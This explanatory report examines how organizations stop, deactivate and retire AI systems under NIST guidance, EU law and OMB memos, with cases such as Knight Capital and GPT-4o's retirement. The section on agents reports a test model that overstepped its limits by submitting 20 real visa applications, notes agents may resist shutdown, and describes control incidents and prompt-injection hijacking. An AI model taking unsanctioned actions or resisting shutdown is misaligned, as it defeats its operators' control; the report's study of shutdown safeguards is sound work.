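Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model would create a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one attack would be about 3%. The Future of Life Institute calls this "accrued risk", meaning that an event with a low probability in the short term becomes much more likely over time.

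The clause covers this case if "catastrophic risks are present" includes unlikely catastrophes, as the word "risks" suggests. But without a minimum probability, the same words would cover a chance of one in a trillion, and almost any powerful technology would have to stop. The developer could set a limit that falls as the number of possible deaths rises:

Highest tolerable probability = p₁ / Nᵃ

Here p₁ is the highest tolerable chance per year of an accident that kills one person, N is the number of deaths in the accident, and a sets how much extra weight the developer gives to large disasters. With a = 1, the limit allows the same expected deaths for accidents of every size, so a developer that tolerates a 1 in 100 chance of one death should tolerate only a 1 in 10 million chance of 100,000 deaths. With a = 1.2, the limit for 100,000 deaths falls to 1 in 100 million.

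The estimated risk of 1 in 1,000 is 10,000 times the more lenient limit. Even if the developer has overestimated the danger by a factor of 1,000, the risk is still ten times that limit. The developer should stop now, despite its uncertainty. ITI's warning about missing data would matter more if the developer had no evidence that the model could help with an attack. In that case, a short delay to test the model would be easier to justify than an indefinite halt.

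### A certain but modest harm

A company's telephone assistant has trouble with some accents and wastes a minute on each of six million calls a year. The harm is certain and adds up to 100,000 hours a year, but no caller is severely harmed. None of the clause's three examples clearly fits this case. The August wording, which had no "such as", would probably not have applied.

McClean argued that known effects, such as the energy AI systems consume, are costs, not risks. NIST's definition of risk does not exclude events that are certain, but the distinction is useful in practice. The company can compare a known cost with the benefits and improve the software while people continue to use it, which is routine under Manage 1.1. If the people losing those minutes are mainly one group of immigrants trying to reach an emergency service, the harm is no longer modest.

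Even a modest harm to each person can be unacceptable when it wrongs them and is easy to end. If an app overcharges ten million customers by $1 each, none of them suffers severe harm, but the company should stop the overcharging at once. The customers get nothing in return for the dollar, and stopping costs the company only money it had no right to.

### A harmful system whose removal also harms

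Suppose a county uses AI to assign ambulances, and its errors cause six deaths a year. The county no longer has enough trained dispatchers to replace it, and training more would take eight weeks. Switching the system off immediately would cause two deaths a week during that time, or 16 in total, while leaving it on would cause about one. The clause allows the county to wait because it calls for stopping "in a safe manner", which here means training the dispatchers first.

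Whether the county should then switch the system off depends on how well people do the job. NIST notes that systems meant to replace human activity need a human baseline for comparison, and that such baselines are hard to establish. If trained dispatchers' errors would cause three deaths a year, compared with the system's six, the county should replace the system. If their errors would cause ten, removing it would lead to four more deaths a year. Six deaths a year may be terrible, but in that case they may also be the best result available until someone improves the software. This second case supports DeepMind's argument that the definition of a safe system should take account of its benefits.

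The argument is easy to abuse because an organization can make itself dependent on a system and then cite that dependence as a reason to keep it. If dispatchers would do better than the software, the county should set a public date for the handover and start training them now. Otherwise, it will still be able to say truthfully next year that people would die if the system were switched off.

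## Superseding, disengaging and deactivating a system in operation

Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes do not fit their intended use, and for people to be assigned responsibilities that they understand. This requires preparation. For example, a county may have to leave a faulty ambulance system running for weeks if it has no trained dispatchers on call, when it could otherwise switch the system off the same afternoon. A shutdown plan also falls short if there is no working switch or if nobody on the night shift is allowed to use it.

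### Three ways to take a system out of use

NIST explains "supersede" as bypassing but does not define "disengage" or "deactivate." In practice, an organization supersedes a system by giving its work to another system or process. It disengages a system by disconnecting it from the task or decision it was influencing, though the system may keep running. It deactivates a system, or one component, by switching it off. The bank could have to do any of the three with its refund agent, which answers customers' questions and refunds fees of up to $50.

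Suppose the bank changes its fees and the agent keeps quoting the old ones. The bank can send all fee questions to employees, who know the new fees, until engineers update the agent. The bank has then superseded the agent for those questions, and the agent can keep answering the rest.

A different fault might lead the agent to refund fees that customers never paid. The bank should then disengage the agent from the payment system. The agent can still recommend refunds, but employees decide on each one. Engineers can compare the recommendations with the employees' decisions to see whether a repair has worked.

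If the agent starts telling customers the balances of other people's accounts, any conversation could do harm. The bank should deactivate it.

Superseding, disengaging and deactivating overlap. A bank that deactivates its AI agent, for example, also needs something to supersede it. The Playbook treats "deactivating/decommissioning" as one step, even though a deactivated system, unlike a decommissioned one, can be returned to service.

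### The Playbook's five triggers

The Playbook largely closes the gap that Manage 2.4 leaves for systems that cause harm while working as intended. It gives five situations in which taking a system out of use may be necessary, and none of them depends on intended use:

- The system reaches the end of its life, for example because the bank has bought a replacement.
- Risks exceed the organization's tolerance thresholds, as when the agent makes too many wrongful refunds.
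- Adequate mitigation is beyond the organization's capacity. The agent may need retraining, which a bank that rents its model cannot do.
- The feasible mitigation fails to meet laws, norms or standards. The bank could reduce fraud by refusing refunds to everyone in certain neighborhoods, but that might be illegal discrimination.
- Monitoring detects an impending risk that nobody can fix in time. Someone might publish a trick for draining refunds on Friday when the repair will take until Wednesday.

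Only the trigger about tolerance depends on the size of the risk. Read literally, the trigger about capacity would apply even to a spelling mistake that the bank could not correct. NIST says only that removal "may be necessary" in these situations, so an organization still has to decide whether the remaining problem is serious enough to justify removal.

### Setting a threshold in advance

The Playbook treats thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system as part of continual monitoring and recommends that organizations review them regularly. NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, 2024) also suggests setting specific criteria for deactivation (the action is reproduced on the reference site myctrl.tools), but neither document gives numerical values.

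An organization can decide when to stop a system by comparing the cost of stopping too early with the cost of stopping too late. Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour for ten hours a day, and 2% of them are normally wrong. About once every 100 days, a fault raises the error rate to 10%. That adds 80 wrong decisions an hour, and if each costs $250 to correct, the fault costs $20,000 an hour. Stopping a healthy agent by mistake costs $5,000 in overtime and lost business.

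Employees check a random sample of 100 decisions every hour, and the bank stops the agent if they find at least k errors. The chance of that happening is:

P(at least k errors) = Σ C(100, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 100

C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j decisions out of 100. Setting p at 0.02 gives a, the chance of a false stop in any hour, and setting it at 0.10 gives d, the chance of catching the fault in any hour. On average the bank needs 1/d checks to catch it. Over 100 days, which contain 1,000 working hours, the expected cost is about:

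1,000 × a × $5,000 + (1/d) × $20,000

| Errors in 100 that trigger a stop | False stops per 100 days | Hours until the bank catches a fault | Expected cost per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 141 | 1.0 | $725,000 |
| 6 | 15 | 1.1 | $99,000 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | $30,000 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.8 | $37,000 |

A threshold of four would stop a healthy agent more than once a day, and employees would soon learn to ignore the stops. A threshold of ten almost never causes a false stop, but it lets a real fault last nearly twice as long. Of the three thresholds, eight costs the least.

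The best threshold depends heavily on the fallback. If employees could take over so smoothly that a false stop cost only $100, a threshold of six would cost about $23,000, compared with about $25,000 for a threshold of eight. An organization that has practiced stopping can therefore justify stopping on weaker evidence.

This kind of averaging suits errors the bank can put right with money. The threshold should be much lower for severe harms, and one confirmed case of the agent revealing a stranger's balance should be enough to meet it. The calculation also assumes that employees can recognize a wrong decision within the hour, but with AI systems they often can't. A March report by NIST (2026) on monitoring AI after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review, describes repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

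### Carrying out the shutdown

Someone needs authority to act when the agent crosses the threshold. In a City of San José template, an agency sets up its AI incident response team before any incident and authorizes the team to take the steps it considers necessary to contain one. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook*, a guide from a security firm, likewise says that a containment step isn't a control unless it has been authorized in advance. The bank might let any shift supervisor stop the agent but let only a senior manager decide to restart it. Supervisors will sometimes stop it needlessly, but that is easy to reverse.

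The fallback has to be ready before the system is switched off. For the refund agent, that means having enough employees with access to the payment system and an up-to-date list of fees. If the bank has cut its customer service staff from 60 people to 15 since the launch, it may have too few people to take over. The bank could check by running the service without the agent for an hour each month.

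The Playbook also suggests working out the upstream and downstream consequences. If the website upstream keeps sending customers to the agent after it stops, they will wait in a queue that nobody is answering. Downstream, a fraud program that reads the agent's refund records might treat the absence of new records as a day without refunds.

The bank can then choose between a partial and a full switch-off. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set out a range of such measures for advanced models in their 2023 paper *Deployment Corrections*. RockCyber lists the options as restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and model shutdown. The milder steps preserve more of the system's benefits, but they work only if the organization knows where the fault is. *AI-IRS*, a response framework from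 Japan's AI Safety Institute, warns that failing to grasp the extent of an incident could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". That risk is a good reason to build better monitoring, but an organization that cannot locate the fault during a serious incident should not hesitate to switch off everything that might contain it.

Users need to know that the system is off, what to do instead, and whether it may already have given them a wrong answer. The Generative AI Profile's suggestions for deactivation include communication plans and procedures for escalating incidents and fixing the problems that caused them.

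Restarting a server may erase the record of what an AI agent was doing, and installing a repair may overwrite the faulty version. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. It lists evidence collection ahead of shutdown. But nobody should delay a shutdown to copy files while harm is continuing. The better solution is to have the system continuously save its records elsewhere.

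The root-cause review comes next, but with AI it may not find a definite cause. Mayer Brown's *Responding to AI Incidents* (2026), a law firm's presentation, notes that an investigator may be unable to reproduce a fault in a system that gives different outputs to the same input, or to explain why the system behaved as it did. For instance, the bank might find that the wrongful refunds stopped when it shortened the agent's instructions, but never learn why.

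An organization in that position needs strict criteria for redeployment because it cannot assume it has removed the cause. The Playbook suggests setting such criteria but does not specify them. The bank could require the agent to pass both the cases it had failed and new ones, then restart it with a $10 refund limit and closer checks. Under the Playbook, the organization should decommission components that cannot meet the criteria, but preserve them.

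### Staged release, feature switches and rollback

Three engineering practices make stopping faster and less disruptive. One is a staged release, in which a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and watches for problems at each stage. A fault that appears in the first stage affects few people, and the old version is still running for everyone else.

A feature switch is a setting that turns one function on or off without installing new software. If the bank has built one for refunds, a supervisor can disconnect the agent from payments in seconds. Without one, an engineer may have to write, test and install a change while the agent keeps issuing refunds.

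Rollback means returning to an earlier version that is known to work. It suits faults introduced by an update, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. It cannot undo payments already made or emails already sent, and it may fail if other parts of the system have changed since the old version last ran.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, had a form of each of these practices on August 1, 2012, when a trading failure cost it more than $460 million. The system was ordinary automated trading software, not AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

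The failure began in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

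Starting July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one checked the work. Installing the code in stages gave little protection because Knight did not first try the new program on a small share of live orders.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unintended stock purchases and $3.15 billion in unintended sales.

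The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no incident procedures to guide its staff. Its technologists looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on all eight servers instead of one.

It was a reasonable guess, since the newest change is usually the first thing to check, but the old code was safe only as long as no order carried the flag. A rollback has to restore the whole combination that used to work, including the inputs and settings. Otherwise it creates a combination that nobody has tested.

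### What a tested fallback would have changed

Knight could have stopped the losses without finding the fault, by disconnecting the router from the market. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to do so. The router handled roughly 1% or more of all trading in US stocks, so disconnecting it would have forced customers to wait or trade elsewhere. But the loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

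An automatic stop could have been much faster. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or nearly $2.5 million per second on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build such a stop.

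Knight depended on people watching a screen. The monitoring tool issued no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them.

Rehearsing the rollback would probably have exposed the other problem. If technicians had removed the new code from a test server and sent it one flagged order, they would have seen Power Peg start. They would then have known to disconnect the router or remove the flag before rolling back the code.

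These conclusions are easier to reach after reading the SEC's order. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay by an engineer who worked in web operations, warns that the order "cannot, and should not" serve as a postmortem, whose purpose includes explaining how an event happened. A regulator looks for missing controls, and some can always be found after an accident. The case for a way to disconnect the router is stronger than the case for any particular check on the installation, because it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen this fault.

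Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not consider broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A root-cause review limited to preventing the same accident can miss similar risks in other systems.

### Systems that depend on a supplier's model

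Most organizations that use AI rent a model from a developer. The bank in the example can disconnect its refund agent, but it cannot retrain the underlying model or roll it back to a version the developer no longer offers. The developer can also change or withdraw the model, and the bank's agent may then fail even though the bank has changed nothing.

The framework's Manage 3.1 and 3.2 outcomes cover products and pre-trained models from other companies. The Playbook suggests applying the organization's own risk tolerance to them, decommissioning any that exceed it, and verifying contingency plans for critical ones. It also warns that poor documentation of pre-trained models makes root causes harder to find. Mayer Brown lists reliance on the third parties that operate a tool as one difficulty in investigating a fault, since they may hold the records that would explain it.

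The bank should settle these matters before signing the contract. It could ask for a fixed version of the model, notice before any change, access to records after an incident, and a phone line that is staffed at night. It should keep its own copy of every conversation. A second supplier is a useful backup only if its product runs on a different model, because otherwise one fault could disable both. The bank must still test its agent on the second model, since instructions that work on one may fail on another.

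### AI agents with tasks under way

Deactivating an agent can leave a task half finished, unlike switching off a program that only answers questions. Suppose a customer has asked a bank's agent to move a savings account, and the bank deactivates the agent after it has closed the old account but before it has opened the new one. The customer's money is then in neither account, and it is possible that no employee knows.

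The bank should therefore stop the agent from accepting new tasks, then list the ones in progress and decide whether to finish, reverse or hand over each one. If the agent is doing damage, the bank should first cancel its passwords and permissions. The bank also has to find any other agents or scheduled jobs that this one has started, since they may keep running after it stops. The bank should be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, because it could ignore or resist an instruction to stop.

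Some effects of an AI system outlast its shutdown. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an episode that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, but switching off the model could not have withdrawn them, and only the department could deal with them.

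NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents no more access than their tasks require, building ways to block or terminate their activity rapidly, and running drills. They also recommend verifying and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume. Their document covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. An agent that an attacker has hijacked with hidden instructions does not count, because someone did instruct it. This distinction helps investigators, but it should not affect the decision to shut an agent down, since both kinds need to be stopped immediately.

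### Gaps in the guidance on AI incidents

NIST's main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, is for cybersecurity incidents (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, NIST presentation), so it fits an attack on the refund agent better than a fault in the agent. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026, *AI Incident Management*) proposed treating attacks on AI separately from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. They planned to update the existing practices for attacks and write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. Given that focus, a bank's wrongful refunds would probably not be a priority.

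More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency's announcement of the report, names several areas for future work, including monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing, resources to help model developers prepare, and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. Clear responsibilities matter most for a shutdown, because a dangerous model will keep running if the bank assumes that the supplier will switch it off and the supplier assumes that each customer will disconnect it.

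Governments have paid more attention to reporting incidents than to stopping them. Reporting is useful, but Knight would still have lost the money if it had reported its failure to the SEC within a minute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, cautions against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the capacity to respond.

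### Stopping under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns parts of this advice into law for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

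If a provider has reason to believe that a system it has already put on the market breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting back systems that deployers already have, taking them out of service or disabling them. Unlike the Playbook's triggers, this duty depends on a breach of the law, so a provider cannot avoid it by raising its risk tolerance.

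Under the 2024 text, these duties would begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

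## Retiring a system for good

A bank that deactivates a faulty AI agent can repair it and return it to service. If the bank instead retires the agent for good, it has to decide what happens to the model, its data, its records and the people who relied on it. Govern 1.7 calls for organizations to have processes for phasing out AI systems safely, without adding risk or making the organization less trustworthy.

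An organization can retire a system without deleting it. In the Playbook's chapter on Govern, NIST warns that "irregular or indiscriminate" deletion may increase an organization's risk, since regulators or investigators may later need to examine the system. Deleting a model soon after people complain about it can also look like destroying evidence. NIST suggests that organizations set a period for storing retired models, which they can list in the same inventory as active ones.

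### What an organization has to settle

Suppose the county that wanted to prevent evictions chose the scoring model and has now used it for four years. To retire it, the county has to deal with:

- Records. If a tenant is suing over the model, the county will be under a legal hold, a duty to preserve possible evidence even if its usual schedule calls for deletion.
- Training data. Privacy rules may require the county to delete old eviction files that archiving rules require it to keep.
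- Copies of the model. There may be some in backups, on the supplier's servers and in a neighboring county.
- People and systems that rely on the model. Caseworkers may be out of practice at choosing cases, and a grant program may read the scores every night.
- Past decisions. Some families went without help because the model gave them low scores.

The Playbook covers most of the steps in retiring a system. Its suggestions include planning the move to any replacement, checking upstream and downstream systems, and keeping whatever someone would need to run or understand the model later, such as its predictions and processed inputs. These records are easy to overlook, but a saved model is of little use in a lawsuit if nobody can reconstruct the information it used about the tenant.

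However, NIST's list of topics for a retirement policy does not include reopening past decisions. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned algorithms, found that most owners who had deployed one did not reconsider the decisions they had made with it. A full review can be expensive. At 10,000 households a year, the county would have 40,000 files to check. It could start with families who still need help and who had low scores despite owing several months' rent.

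### The algorithmic imprint

An owner who reverses a system's decisions may not undo all of its effects. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) use the title phrase for consequences that persist after an algorithm is gone. They studied the grading of A-levels, British school-leaving exams that students take in more than 160 countries and that largely determine who gets into which university.

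In 2020 the exam boards canceled the summer exams because of COVID-19. Teachers instead estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject, with no ties allowed. An algorithm then adjusted the grades using the estimates, the rankings and the school's past results. A strong student could therefore lose marks because earlier students at the same school had done badly.

The results came out on August 11 and led to protests around the world. Six days later Cambridge International, one of the exam boards, withdrew the results and promised that no student would get a grade below their teacher's estimate.

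To find out what remained of the algorithm after its withdrawal, the researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, nearly all of them twice, and had 103 informal conversations. None of the 33 had a lower grade after the revision, and many had a higher one, so withdrawing the algorithm helped them.

But the boards had not asked teachers to grade again, and the ranking had influenced the original estimates. If two students both deserved an A, a teacher who had to rank one above the other might have given the second a B. The boards had demanded rankings without ties only because the algorithm needed them, yet any grades lowered this way stayed in place after the algorithm was dropped. Every teacher told the researchers that they would have graded differently without the ranking.

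Teachers' mistaken beliefs about the algorithm may have had a similar effect. They usually marked practice exams harshly to make students work harder, and many expected the algorithm to raise their estimates to compensate. Where a harsh practice mark had lowered an estimate, the revision did not correct it.

The episode also damaged relationships. One teacher missed 83 calls in two hours on results day, many from angry students. Many students apologized afterward, but participants still described a sense of injustice a year later.

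The study is better evidence of what people experienced than of how many grades were wrong. The researchers asked teachers to imagine, long after the event, how they would have graded under other rules, but had no one regrade a class. In the second interviews, they also prompted participants with the idea of an imprint, which may have encouraged them to find one. Some of the trouble came from canceling the exams, since teachers would probably have had to estimate grades even without an algorithm.

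Still, the ranking shows that an organization retiring a system should look for anything people collected, changed or stopped doing for the system's sake. The exam boards could have asked for new estimates without rankings, though they may not have had time with university places at stake.

### Orders to delete models

Developers must retire some models because of how they obtained the data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has made several companies destroy such models. Lawyers call this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over its profits. The FTC first used it in 2019, according to the law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*.

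Everalbum, which ran a photo app called Ever, was an early case. The FTC alleged that the company turned on facial recognition for most users without asking, and that it broke a promise to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using customers' photos and videos. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company had 90 days to destroy the models and confirmed the deletion in January 2022 under its new name, Paravision.

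In another case, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo marketed a weight loss app to children as young as eight and collected their personal information without parents' permission, according to the FTC (2022). The settlement, which a court approved in March 2022, required the companies to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

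The FTC's recent actions suggest less enthusiasm for the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given another company nearly three million users' photos in 2014. The announced terms prohibit OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but do not require anyone to delete a model. That month FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

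Clarifai, the facial recognition developer that received the photos, deleted them anyway, along with the models it had trained on them. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) adds that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and that the company did not respond when asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026, it required an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed information about 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

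### Whether deleting a model undoes the harm

Deleting a model prevents a company from using it again, but it does not undo what the company has already done with it. If a facial recognition model led a shop to bar someone by mistake, deleting the model does not compensate that person.

The company also keeps what it earned in the meantime. Suppose a model brings in $1 million a year and a better one would replace it after five years. Having to delete it after three years costs the company $2 million, while having to delete it after twelve costs nothing. Clarifai had the OkCupid photos for about twelve years. Fines could take away the earlier profits, but Reuters notes that the FTC cannot impose them for the violations alleged in the OkCupid case. In such cases, a prompt deletion order may be one of the few penalties with a noticeable effect on a company.

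Deletion is also hard to verify. A company may have used the old model to label data for its successor, which retains some of what the first model learned. The Everalbum settlement covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, wording broad enough to include some of these successors, but an outsider would struggle to trace them.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that deleting a model is often an inappropriate remedy, and notes that people now also call for it when the harm comes from how someone uses a system. The criticism is convincing in many of those cases. A bank that uses a sound model to deny loans unfairly should change its decisions and compensate the applicants, and deleting the model would do neither. Deletion is much easier to justify when a company built a model mainly from data it had no right to. If only a thousand of a billion training photos were improper,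 retraining without them might be fairer to the model's other users, provided the company pays for it.

Destroying a model can hurt its victims, because they may need it as evidence. A regulator could reduce this problem by having an independent laboratory test the model and record its errors before the company deletes it.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

A deletion order works only if the company controls every copy, and a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. It can still remove the file from its own website, warn users and ask other sites to take down their copies, which will reduce casual use. But if 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99% of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can share it again. The people who keep their copies are likely to include anyone who wanted the model for something harmful. Others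 may have built modified versions under different names.

Manage 2.4's three ways of taking a system out of use therefore work only for copies the developer runs itself. Before publishing weights, a developer should assume that the model will be available indefinitely, including to people with better tools for misusing it than exist today. A risk that is acceptable while the developer can switch the model off may be unacceptable once the weights are published.

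Permanence also has a benefit. A hospital that depends on a published model can keep using it after the developer loses interest, whereas users of a hosted model lose it when the developer withdraws it.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users said they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and that they needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas.

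On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now had better personalities and more options for adjusting their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure covers all users, it understates the attachment to GPT-4o, because only paying users could choose it. Even 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users protested again and others tried to build their own versions.

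Some of the users' attachment to GPT-4o may have come from a fault in the model. It was known for pleasing people, and OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to it for excessive flattery. The users' reaction therefore does not prove that OpenAI should have kept it. But people who rely on a flawed system can still be hurt by losing it suddenly, so their dependence is a good reason to withdraw it gradually, even when it does not justify keeping it.

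Users who switched could not count on the next model lasting either. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company improved GPT-5.1 and other models in response to their feedback, but retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o.

### Notice periods and preserved models

ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final removal. In the announcement, OpenAI promised to be clear about what was changing and when, but did not commit to a minimum notice period. It treated organizations more gently. GPT-4o remained available through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses, so a bank's agent built on it would have continued to work. OpenAI also offers businesses and universities some older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

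How much notice is reasonable depends on why the developer is retiring the model. If the model is dangerous, users may get none. If it is only old or expensive to run, the developer can wait while customers test a replacement. That testing could easily take a bank more than 15 days.

Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its models after retirement, for at least as long as the company exists. This covers every model it releases publicly and every model it puts to significant internal use from now on. It also plans to interview each model it retires and write a report on it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed these steps as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI developers.

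Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives reasons for caution about retiring models, including downsides for users, limits on research, and possible risks to safety and to the models' own welfare. Anthropic normally ends public access to retired models, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company kept Opus 3 available to paying users.

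Keeping the weights lets a developer restore a model if people turn out to need it, and lets researchers examine it if someone later discovers a fault. But the developer has to guard the files against theft for as long as they exist, which matters more if it retired the model for being dangerous. A promise to keep the weights could not override a court order to destroy them, and it would end if the company did. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors might decide what happened to the weights.

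## The duty of US federal agencies to stop noncompliant AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so a company breaks no rule by ignoring its recommendations about stopping. But since 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, has required agencies to stop using certain AI systems that lack minimum safeguards.

OMB wrote its own list of practices and required agencies to stop using AI that does not comply with them, rather than making NIST's framework compulsory. An agency cannot avoid this requirement by raising its risk tolerance, as a company can under NIST's clause, but it has a lot of say over which of its systems the list covers.

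### The 2024 rule and its replacement

OMB issued its first memo on the subject, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on March 28, 2024. It covered AI with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply the memo's minimum practices "or else stop using" the AI. If a particular use could not feasibly meet that deadline, the agency could request an extension of up to one year before October 15, 2024. OMB would not renew an extension.

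M-24-10 also had a version of NIST's cease clause. If a system's risks to rights or safety exceeded an acceptable level and mitigation did not reduce them enough, the agency had to stop using it as soon as practicable. OMB did not say what level of risk was acceptable, which is also a weakness of NIST's clause.

At least one commenter doubted that OMB had the authority to order agencies to stop using noncompliant AI. OMB's reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), bases that authority on the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act and OMB's older power to set binding policy on agencies' information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in advance. The rule is therefore binding, but an agency that breaks it faces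 no fixed penalty.

On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, OMB Director Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Agencies had 365 days to document the minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. An agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use does not comply, and must also stop using the AI if proper risk mitigation is impossible.

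| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Extensions | Up to one year, on request | None |
| Benefits and risks | Agencies should not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Agencies document expected benefits and potential impacts |
| Who can find that a presumed use is not covered | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
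| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under certain conditions |
| Notice of adverse decisions, and a way to opt out | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Not among the minimum practices |

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) argues that the continuity between the two memos is more striking than the differences. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House. The paper finds that the memos cover largely the same range of AI, although the new list of presumed high-impact uses leaves out voting infrastructure and many uses in education. The largest changes it identifies are a more explicit focus on managing risk and a lower priority for bias and equity.

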